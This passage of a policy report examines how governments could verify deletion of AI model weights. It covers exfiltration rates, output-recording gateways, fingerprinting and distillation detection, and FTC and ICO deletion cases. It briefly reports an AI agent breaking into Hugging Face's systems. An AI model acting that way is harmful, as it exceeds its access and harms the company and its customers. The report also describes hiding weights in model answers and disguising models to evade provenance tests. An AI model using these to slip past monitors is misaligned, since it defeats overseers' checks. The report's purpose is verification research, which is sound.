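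On 9 November, after bringing in investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. These findings concerned the same early-October breach, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The first statement may have accurately described what Fireworks knew on 9 October, but a customer who took it as proof that the weights were safe would have been wrong for a month.

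"Incomplete" could describe part of a weights file, which may be useless, or a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which may work quite well. An intruder who could read a file may or may not have copied it.

Fireworks' customers depended on the company to tell them about the breach. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Notion, which makes workplace software, learned of the incident on 2 November, disconnected its systems and deleted all its data at Fireworks. Four days later, Fireworks warned Notion that intruders might have accessed customer data. Notion had by then done everything a deletion order could have required of it at Fireworks, but those steps could not delete any copy taken in October.

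Other companies have issued similar reassurances. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI said that "at this time" there were "no indications of this individual inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating model weights", according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). That statement was provisional and covered only one person. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems in July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models. The company was still assessing whether the intruder had affected customers' data. A search for tampering wouldn't reveal copying, since copying leaves the original unchanged.

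How reassuring such a statement should be depends on whether investigators would have found a trace if there had been a theft. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that an intruder copied the weights, and *d* the chance that an investigation would detect it. If the investigation finds nothing, the chance of a theft falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p*, the chance of a theft before anyone checks the logs, is 10%. If the logs are thorough and would reveal 95% of thefts, finding no sign of one lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If they are patchy and would reveal half, it falls only to 5.3%, and with no logs it stays at 10%.

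Intruders with valid credentials lower *d*, because their activity resembles normal work. David reports that someone used a vendor's valid credentials to read drivers' licence data from a cloud environment Uber had built for that vendor, without triggering Uber's alerts. Uber traces the incident to Fireworks. An employee with permission to read the weights is even harder to notice.

An inspector would therefore want records to support a company's statement, showing which systems kept logs, how far back the logs go, whether the intruder could have edited them, and who examined them. A developer under a deletion order may not look very hard for a stolen copy because it would rather not find one.

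### How long a copy takes to leave

A 2 TB weights file contains 16 trillion bits. Dividing that number by a connection's speed in bits per second gives the shortest time in which someone could send the file.

| Speed of the connection | 2 TB model | 0.5 TB compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
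| 100 Mb/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |

At data-centre speeds, a thief can copy the file out before anyone can react to an alarm. Developers can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic announced early limits of this kind in May 2025. With a limit of 10 Mb/s, a thief needs more than two weeks of uninterrupted transfer to copy out the full-size model, and security staff have that long to notice.

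The limit has to leave room for legitimate traffic, so a limit on volume alone can't protect weights on a very busy cluster that serves customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) considers a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. A common format for sending answers adds about 200 bytes to every token. At full capacity, the cluster would send out 80 GB a second, as much data as a 2 TB model every 25 seconds. Stripping the format down to about 4 bytes per token would lengthen this to 21 minutes.

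It works much better for an archive or a research cluster, where little data needs to leave. There, a running total of outgoing data can also show afterwards whether a copy could have been sent. If a tamper-proof meter shows that only 50 GB has left an archive over a connection since the model arrived, nobody can have sent a 0.5 TB copy that way. Inspectors would need a meter on every connection and an estimate of the size of the smallest version of the model still worth having. The site would also need guards and searches, because a meter can't detect a drive that someone carries out of the building.

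### A record of everything that crosses the boundary

For a busy cluster, a verifier has to know what the outgoing data is. Cankaya and colleagues' paper, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, proposes a way to do this without letting the verifier read it. They designed the system to catch AI work that a developer has not declared, but a weights file leaving the cluster would show up in the same record. It would work like this:

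1. The developer isolates the cluster so that every connection to the outside world passes through one kind of gateway device, and both sides watch the building to make sure that there is no other way out.
2. The gateway rewrites the parts of each message that could carry hidden signals and sends messages out on a fixed schedule. Where it needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.
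3. The gateway computes hashes of the contents and sends the verifier only those hashes.
4. The developer keeps the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them. The developer sends the data to a secure facility, which checks that they match the hashes and reruns the declared work to see whether it really produces that output.

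The hashes commit the developer to an account of what it sent before it knows which parts the verifier will check. If it sent out weights and described them as answers to customers, it would later have to produce either the weights or other data with the same hash, which is infeasible to find.

Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same computer chip, so the design does not rely on one. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, lets each side see what the other's equipment sends. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the developer has not altered them.

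Random challenges would catch a large, careless transfer fairly easily. The 200,000-chip cluster would send out about 207 million GB a month. A 2 TB file is roughly one part in 100,000 of that, so the verifier would need about 310,000 challenges over the month for a 95% chance of hitting part of the file. That is about 10,000 a day, which computers could handle.

A careful developer could do better by hiding data in the model's answers. Outputs can vary slightly between runs on different hardware, so the checking facility has to tolerate small differences, which can carry information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, with the cluster running at full capacity and the developer controlling every answer, 40 Mb/s could leak this way, enough to copy out a 1 TB model in under three days. Another of the leftover channels would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, so copying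 out a 2 TB model would take more than 40 million years.

The record therefore limits the amount that can be copied to the leftover rate multiplied by the time. To rule out the loss of a 0.5 TB version over a year, the verifier would have to keep total leakage below about 127,000 bits a second, around 1/300 of the worst case. This may be possible, because Cankaya and colleagues cite recent work in which the same hardware and settings reproduce a model's output exactly. The facility would then have almost no differences to tolerate.

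Nobody has yet built the gateway. A software simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. They leave physical monitoring of the building and the search for undeclared data centres to others.

### Why the record starts on the day of installation

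Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, agrees to install gateways in June and receives a deletion order in December. The hashes can support a claim about what left the cluster between June and December, but they don't cover March to June, when the developer could have made any number of copies. By the copying argument, the record from June onwards would look the same whether or not the developer had made them.

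The gateways have to be in place before training begins for the record to cover the model's whole life. The verifier would then know that the first copy was created inside the boundary. Deployment extends the boundary to every data centre that serves the model. The record would show each transfer as a declared movement of weights, and each receiving site would need its own gateways from the day the file arrived. If even one partner lacked them, any number of copies could have left its site unrecorded.

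Every frontier model in use today predates such a system. For these models, inspectors can only look for the copies themselves.

### Searching for something that gives off no signal

A stored model gives off no radiation and needs no factory or fuel. The drive that holds it looks like any other and could be in any of millions of homes and offices. A random search has almost no chance of finding it, so inspectors need an informant or other evidence of where to look.

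*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists three ways of learning from people, which it describes as among the quickest to put in place: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper deals with projects that use thousands of chips for months and involve a large workforce, whereas keeping a copy of a file may involve only one person.

The number of people matters a great deal. If *n* people know about a hidden copy and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

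1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of revealing a secret within a year (*q* = 5%), a secret shared by 50 people has a 92% chance of coming out in that time. With two people, the chance is just under 10%. Assuming that people act independently overstates the chance of exposure, because whoever organises the secret will pick people who are loyal, frightened or equally guilty. The 2025 study also warns that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

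A whistleblower programme is therefore more likely to expose a copy that a company or government keeps as a matter of policy than one that a single engineer keeps on a drive, because people have to approve an official copy, store it and keep track of where it is.

Interviews can help even when nobody confesses. Inspectors can separately ask the people who ran the storage systems how many backups they made and who requested them, then compare the answers with each other and with the access logs. This may reveal an honest mistake, such as a forgotten test server, quite quickly, but it may not catch a practised liar. According to the study, governments could abuse lie-detection technology if it improved.

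Intelligence agencies might intercept a conversation about a hidden copy or recruit someone who has seen it. But they may not want to explain how they know, and other governments have to decide whether to believe them. This makes intelligence more useful for directing an inspection than for proving a violation.

Once inspectors have a particular device, they can examine it forensically by comparing its files with known hashes, looking for large blocks of numbers that resemble weights, and checking the operating system's records of which drives were connected and when. Those records can reveal another drive to search for. But an encrypted file reveals little beyond its size, and finding nothing on one device doesn't rule out a copy on another.

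The remaining way to detect a hidden copy is to recognise it in use, which may be possible if it powers a public service or turns up in an attack, but not if nobody runs it. People noticed Miqu because they could run it and compare its answers with those of Mistral's other models.

### Storing a copy and running one

Running the model takes specialised chips, which are easier to track than files. The number needed depends on what the holder wants to do with the model. The following estimates assume chips with 80 GB of memory, in eight-chip servers that each draw up to about 10 kilowatts.

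| What the holder does | Chips | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the model on a drive | 0 | None |
| Runs one compressed copy (0.5 TB) | 8 | 10 kW |
| Runs one full-size copy (2 TB) | 25 | about 40 kW |
| Runs 1,000 full-size copies | 25,000 | about 31,000 kW |

The last of these is a large data centre. It needs a substantial grid connection and cooling plant, and chip makers would have records of the order. Inspectors who already monitored large collections of AI chips would have a good chance of finding it and could then ask what it was running. The same monitoring would make it hard to use a hidden copy as the starting point for a large new training run.

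Unlike a cluster, a single server would fit in an ordinary office. The holder could also rent one, in which case the best evidence would be a cloud company's customer records. Even at a tenth of the speed per chip that Cankaya and colleagues assume for their cluster, a server with eight chips would produce roughly 100 million words a day.

How much a hidden copy matters depends on why governments wanted the model deleted. If they fear that a rival will use it across a whole economy or army, they can get considerable assurance by monitoring chips, even if a copy survives on a drive somewhere. The holder could still start using the copy again if the monitoring ended. Governments may instead fear that a few people will use the model to attack computer networks or design a weapon. One server may be enough for that, and monitoring aimed at large data centres would probably miss it.

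## Do distilled and fine-tuned models keep what was deleted, and can they be recognised?

A developer could destroy every copy of a model's weights while another company kept running a model built from it. That model may contain the original weights in altered form, as with fine-tuning, or it may contain none of them and have been trained on the original's outputs instead, as with distillation. The difference matters to a verifier because the most reliable tests of whether one model was built from another work by finding traces of the original weights.

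### Models that reuse the weights

Fine-tuning, quantisation, merging and pruning all start from a model's finished weights. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and pruning removes layers or individual units to make a model smaller. All four methods cost far less than training from scratch because they keep most of what the original learned. For a deletion order, the resulting models are best thought of as altered copies. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) calls post-trained or quantised models "derived", as opposed to models trained independently from scratch.

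### Models that learn from the answers

Distillation trains one model, called the student, using only the outputs of another, called the teacher. In looser versions, developers mix a strong model's outputs with human writing as synthetic training data, or have the strong model write exercises and grade the student's attempts. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without receiving any of its weights.

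A deletion order can't remove answers that outsiders have already saved, and anyone who has them can use them to train a student model after the original model is deleted. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a weights file, but they do little to stop people from collecting answers, because a deployed model has to send answers to its users.

In 2026, three US developers accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven companies and gave much larger numbers for some of them.

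| Company accused | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May–July 2026) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July 2026) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

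Anthropic says the seventh company, SenseTime, bought some of its transcripts from data vendors. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic had given a separate figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures can't be added together.

If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens at four bytes each, Moonshot's first 3.4 million exchanges would take up about 27 GB, roughly a seventieth of a 2 TB weights file. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability a student gained. Anthropic says that in its own research it achieved substantial gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that is right,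 a student could keep the ability that led a government to order the deletion, without the teacher's safeguards. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check the account records behind its attributions.

In a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Google said that attempts to distil its Gemini models had increased over the preceding year, according to Just Security.

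Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the US government's allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

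The US government first accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued then that the abilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A presidential memorandum in June also targeted Chinese distillation, according to Stan's *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China* (2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

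The advisory is poor evidence of which model descends from which. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The Claude and GPT models came out after that period, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers had pointed in July to a lack of evidence for such claims, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. A deletion agreement would need a way to settle such disputes by examining the models themselves.

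### Comparing two sets of weights

If inspectors have the weights of both models, they can usually tell whether one came from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on the fact that training starts from random numbers. Each layer of a network contains thousands of units in no particular order, so unit 1 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 1 in a model that started from different random numbers. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in their places. The basic test works like this:

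1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
2. Pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the pairing matches unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on more often than chance would.
4. Combine the results for all the layers into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models had started independently.

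Inspectors can use the p-value to choose their rate of false accusations. If they accuse only when the p-value is below one in a million, they will wrongly accuse about one in every million unrelated models.

Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same seven-billion-parameter design. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with negligible p-values. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Meta used to train the original Llama 2. The method also linked Miqu, the model that leaked in 2024, to Llama 2, confirming what Mistral's chief executive had said about its origin.

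Someone can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't affect the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues so designed another test that compares the signals units produce as the model processes text. In the models they studied, each unit combines two such signals, and shuffling the units moves both together. The test pairs one model's units with the other's using the first signal, repeats the pairing using the second, and checks whether the two pairings agree.

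This version again identified every related pair. It also worked when the researchers replaced each of a model's 32 layers in turn with a wider one trained from scratch to imitate it. It can compare models of different designs, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B from which Meta had pruned the smaller Llama 3.2 models. The p-values are no longer mathematically exact, although on 141 unrelated pairs they behaved much as exact ones would. It is also impossible to list in advance every way someone might disguise a model.

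Comparing the models' answers was much less reliable. By one standard measure, Code Llama, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two separately trained models did.

### Questioning a model from outside

The owner of a suspect model will often let outsiders send it questions but not see its weights. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a trace that inspectors can detect with this access. Language models memorise text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage, and checks whether that probability rises with the passage's place in the original model's training run. Developers normally shuffle the training data, so an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with that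 order.

The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over many passages. In a test of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. In one of the families, the three models with the weakest results had escaped detection, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also showed that the documentation of one public model almost certainly named the wrong training data.

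Further training makes the trace harder to find. For most of the fine-tuned models, the researchers used between 100,000 and 5 million query tokens. For one model that had undergone further training on 544 billion tokens, it took 64 million query tokens to reach a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. For another, with 2.3 trillion tokens of further training, it took 256 million query tokens to get below 10⁻⁴.

When inspectors have only text from a suspect model, they can test a few hundred tokens of it with a method from Kuditipudi and colleagues, which repeats the last part of the original model's training with the data in a different order. The method requires a checkpoint of the original model, which a deletion order would normally destroy. In small-scale experiments, the method also stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on as little as 1% as much data as its original training used.

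Creating the fingerprint described in *Stemma* (2026) requires the original model's next-token probabilities, but testing a suspect model then requires only its text output. The method assumes that the suspect model's owner has not tried to detect the test questions or alter the answers, which inspectors could not safely assume.

Inspectors would also need to know which model is answering. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. If so, an outside tester might have found a perfect match with Claude because Claude was answering. A suspect could also forward test questions to a model that isn't derived from the deleted one, so inspectors should run the suspect's files on hardware that the inspectors control.

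### When only the answers were used

Zhu and colleagues define models as independent if they were trained from separate random starting points. A student trained from its own starting point therefore passes their tests as independent, even if it learned everything from another model's outputs. The training-order test might still find a faint trace of the teacher, since the teacher's answers depend on how it was trained, but the derived models in Kuditipudi and colleagues' experiments had all inherited weights.

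Researchers have therefore developed separate tests for distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares a student with an earlier checkpoint of itself. It measures how much more the later version favours each candidate teacher's answers, then picks the teacher whose answers gained most consistently. The method identified the teacher with near-perfect accuracy, but a suspect could refuse to hand over the earlier checkpoint or supply a misleading one. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) instead needs the student's weights but not the teacher's.

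*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) introduces SCOUT, a method for identifying a student model's teacher using only text from the student and the candidate teachers. In tests on public models that descended from students of DeepSeek-R1 and that other groups had trained further, SCOUT picked the documented teacher every time. This suggests that a teacher's influence on style can survive quite a lot of later training. However, these models' origins were openly documented, and a developer hiding a banned model's influence could rewrite that model's answers before training on them.

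Ranking candidates can also mislead. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some methods choose the most similar model from a list. These methods are poorly suited to a merged model, which has several parents.

The original developer can make distilled models easier to detect by marking its outputs in advance. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a secret key to give text a slight statistical preference for certain tokens, and a student model trained on that text acquires the same preference. In the paper's experiment, the student's preference was well past the threshold for a one-in-100 chance of a false alarm. An inspector who used that threshold to screen 500 models that were not trained on the marked text would expect to wrongly flag five, so a treaty would need a stricter one. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) designs the marks so that student models will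 learn them. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and code, it offered a better balance between detection and text quality than earlier methods. Neither technique can mark answers that a model has already given.

### What to keep when the model is gone

Every test compares the suspect model with a reference, and the best reference is the deleted model itself. An inspectorate could keep a sealed copy for testing, but then the model would still exist and someone could steal it. Other references preserve less of the model.

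| Test | What inspectors would keep | Can it recognise a model trained only on the outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | A 32-byte fingerprint | No |
| Weight comparison (Zhu and colleagues) | The weights, or perhaps part of them | No |
| Training-order test (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Some training passages and their order | Not demonstrated |
| Comparison of answers (SCOUT) | A sample of the model's answers | Yes, if the teacher is among the candidates |
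| Watermark (*TextSeal*) | The secret key and some marked text | Yes, if the developer marked the outputs |

A hash of the deleted model reveals nothing about its weights, but it matches only exact copies. Keeping part of the weights for comparison might be a good compromise, since Zhu and colleagues can compare individual layers. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, one of the large matrices they compare makes up less than 1% of the weights and can't answer questions on its own. Inspectors would have to keep their choice of layer secret, because a cheat who knew which layer they had chosen could remove or replace it. Researchers would also need to find out how small a sample still gives reliable results.

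The record of training order is less sensitive. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers who don't want to reveal all their data could disclose only part of the record, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles. A record of a million 64-token passages would take up about 256 MB. The developer should register a hash of the record before anyone trains a model that it might later claim was derived from its own. Otherwise, it could test a rival's model, sort the passages by how well that model had memorised them, and present the result as its own training order.

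Stored answers from the deleted model are the most useful reference for catching distillation, but they could also be used to train another student model. An inspectorate could limit this risk by keeping only a few thousand answers and guarding them. It could also guard the questions, because a suspect who learned them could train a model to answer them differently. SCOUT's published tests used answers from models that were still available, so an agreement that relied on stored answers would first have to test whether the method works with them.

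### Where descent should end

Even with perfect tests, governments would have to decide which descendants of a model must be deleted. The narrowest workable rule would cover the original weights and any model that reuses them. Inspectors could enforce it with Zhu and colleagues' tests wherever they had access to a suspect model's weights, but a company could evade it by training a student model on the original model's answers before the deadline.

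A rule that covered every model trained on the outputs would close that gap, but it would also apply to much of the field. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If this is true, an order to delete Opus 4.6 and everything trained on its answers could also require deleting Qwen models and any models others have built on them. People also post AI-written text online, where other developers collect it without knowing its source. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* describes the ancestry of modern models as "deeply entangled", which makes it hard even to assemble clean test cases.

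Governments could draw the line somewhere in between, for instance by covering only student models whose developers deliberately collected the outputs in bulk. That would exempt a company that picked up a few AI-written web pages, but inspectors would have to examine developers' training data and establish intent. Some companies might be able to show that they avoided distilling rivals' models. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

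If governments are worried about a particular ability, such as designing weapons, they could instead test suspect models for it and ignore their ancestry. This would catch a dangerous student model however its developer had disguised it. It would also catch models that had acquired the ability independently, so it would amount to a limit on what any model may do. The original model's developer may find that easier to accept than a rule that applies only to descendants of its model.

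### Training the model again

The developer could also train a new model from scratch, since a deletion order that covers only weights leaves it with the code, the training data and the people who know how to use them. If the new model started from new random weights, it would match no old hash and would pass the weight comparison as independent. The training-order test would flag it only if the developer had reused the old sequence of training data.

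Rebuilding a model takes less computing as researchers find more efficient training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computing needed to reach the same ability falls 36-fold in two years. The table applies this rate to a model that originally took 90 days and $100 million worth of computing to train.

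| Time after deletion | Computing needed, compared with the original run | Training time on the original cluster | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of it | 90 days | $100 million |
| 1 year | 1/6 | 15 days | $17 million |
| 2 years | 1/36 | 2.5 days | $2.8 million |
| 3 years | 1/216 | 10 hours | $460,000 |

These figures leave out any fall in chip prices, and they hold only if the developer knows the newer methods and progress continues at the same pace. An average rate may also not apply to every ability, so the figures are only a rough guide.

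The same estimate shows when less wealthy groups could catch up. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a group with a fraction *s* of the original computing can match the original run after

ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*) years

If efficiency improved sixfold a year (*g* = 6), a group with 1% of the computing would need to wait about 2.6 years. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the wait would be about 4.2 years.

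Deletion therefore causes the longest delay for groups that could not have trained the model themselves. The original developer could train a replacement within months unless something else, such as a cap on training compute, prevented it. A fixed cap would soon be too high because training keeps getting more efficient. To keep the deleted model out of reach, governments would have to lower the cap about sixfold every year or slow the research that makes training more efficient.

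## How do regulators check orders to delete data and models?

In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first ordered a company to destroy algorithms built on improperly obtained data. Its orders have mostly concerned systems much smaller than a frontier model, such as those for personality scoring and face recognition. But they show how officials check deletion in practice, which is usually by accepting a signed statement from the company.

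### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used a Facebook quiz app to collect data about quiz takers and their Facebook friends. His company supplied the data and the personality scores he derived from it to SCL Elections, a British firm acting for its political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica. The data covered at least 30 million identifiable Americans. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook told Kogan, SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica to delete it.

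Facebook received only assurances that the data had been deleted. In April 2017 Alexander Nix, who ran both SCL and Cambridge Analytica, signed a certificate for SCL declaring the data "accounted for and permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage", according to the UK Information Commissioner's Office's final letter to Parliament on the affair (ICO, 2020).

The ICO used internal emails and interviews with former employees to establish what had happened. In early 2016, SCL's staff searched the servers by keyword and deleted data that came from Kogan's company. Around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts that deleted more of it from linked databases, backup files and cloud storage. One of those databases was called "kogan_import", so the first search had left a database with Kogan's name in place for more than a year. The ICO also found that employees were unsure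 how well the deletion had worked.

Nix could not have vouched for every copy anyway. The ICO found evidence that the data had also reached the company Eunoia Technologies and the universities of Cambridge and Toronto, and that some people kept data in personal Gmail accounts. Investigators could not always tell whether a file had come from Kogan's app. They had to go through 700 TB of material, 42 laptops and computers, and 31 servers, and some of the devices were encrypted or damaged.

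Christopher Wylie, a former employee, spoke to journalists, which is how the public learned that copies survived. In March 2018 the *New York Times* reported that it had seen some of the raw data. Facebook then sent forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office, nearly a year after accepting Nix's certificate. The auditors withdrew at the ICO's request so that the ICO could carry out its own search.

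The ICO then asked the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their data. Facebook had relied on the same kind of evidence, and it had proved unreliable. The ICO did not have to rely on such assurances for the equipment it had seized. Before returning that equipment, its staff made sure where necessary that "any data, models and derivatives" were destroyed. The ICO also arranged for a forensic contractor to destroy several items that nobody would claim.

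### The first order to destroy algorithms

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, from November 2019, covered the Facebook data and anything that originated from it even in part, "including any algorithms or equations". The order took effect 60 days after the FTC served it. From then, the company had:

- 10 days to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it;
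- the same 10 days to delete everything the order covered, or, for material held by an authority such as the ICO, 10 days from its return;
- 30 days to confirm all this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

Officials can use the list of recipients to look for copies outside the company. The order also allowed the FTC to inspect and copy records and computer equipment, and to obtain the passwords, but it did not require anyone to check the deletion.

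Little was left of Cambridge Analytica to carry out the order. It had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the FTC's complaint, so the commissioners took the alleged facts as established. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* records among these facts that other people or organisations still had the data or models based on it, even though Kogan and SCL had certified deletion. The FTC accepted this unchallenged, but it fits what the ICO discovered. A bankruptcy trustee now had legal authority to act for the company, so any sworn statement would presumably have come from someone who had never run its servers.

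### Everalbum and the one-sentence answer

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. Its 2021 settlement, in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, gave it 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete numerical descriptions it had made of faces without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms developed even partly from users' biometric data. The company had to swear to each deletion separately. If another law required it to keep any of this material, it had to describe the material and the legal reason, then swear to its deletion once the obligation ended.

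During the order's 20-year term, the FTC can demand further sworn reports and records, which the company must produce within 10 days. Its staff can also interview anyone connected with the company who agrees to talk, and can pose as customers. These powers could be useful against a company that still sells a banned model, but less so against one that keeps the model on a disconnected drive.

A year after the order, the company, by then called Paravision, had to file a sworn report describing in detail how it had complied. In the public version, which refers to records up to 5 May 2022, Paravision answers the deletion clause in one sentence, confirming that it submitted its written statements on time. It doesn't say there how many models it had, where it stored them or how it erased them. The earlier statements may contain more detail.

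Elsewhere in the report, Paravision states that none of the technology it sells was trained on data from the Ever app. Outsiders might be able to test this claim. An inspector with a sample of the old model's weights could check whether the new models reused them, but the deletion clause did not require the company to give the FTC a sample before destroying the model.

Everalbum's compliance report is public only because an advocacy group asked for it. According to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*, the group had spent years urging the FTC to publish compliance reports, and the agency agreed to publish Everalbum's without waiting for a freedom-of-information request.

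### Later orders

The FTC used the same approach for children's data. In 2022, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo agreed to delete data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission, along with any models built from it. They had to confirm under penalty of perjury that they had destroyed the models. In 2023, the education company Edmodo accepted a similar requirement for models built from children's data collected without permission from a parent or school.

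The order against Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, went further because other companies had handled its data. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. It had to delete the images and any models derived from them, and tell third parties that had received the images to delete them too. Perez notes that the court's February 2024 order gave the company 45 days to delete its own copies and again relied on a sworn statement. Telling a supplier to delete a model does not confirm that the supplier has deleted it. The order also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. This ban is easier to check because inspectors can visit the shops and examine the cameras and the software they use.

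In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring the location-data brokers Gravy Analytics and Venntel to delete historic location data and products developed from it. The order made exceptions for data that people had agreed to share or that no longer identified them.

European regulators can put more of the burden of proof on the company. In October 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined the US face-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to delete data about people in France. Clearview had two months to comply and prove it had, after which it would owe €100,000 a day. It sent no proof, and in 2023 CNIL demanded another €5.2 million. Failing to provide proof was itself a violation, so CNIL could impose the second penalty without finding a surviving copy of the data. But the penalty did not delete anything, and CNIL had little power over a company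 based in another country.

### Copyright cases

US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of unlawful copies and of the equipment used to make them. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set containing its articles. In May 2025, a judge in the case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September.

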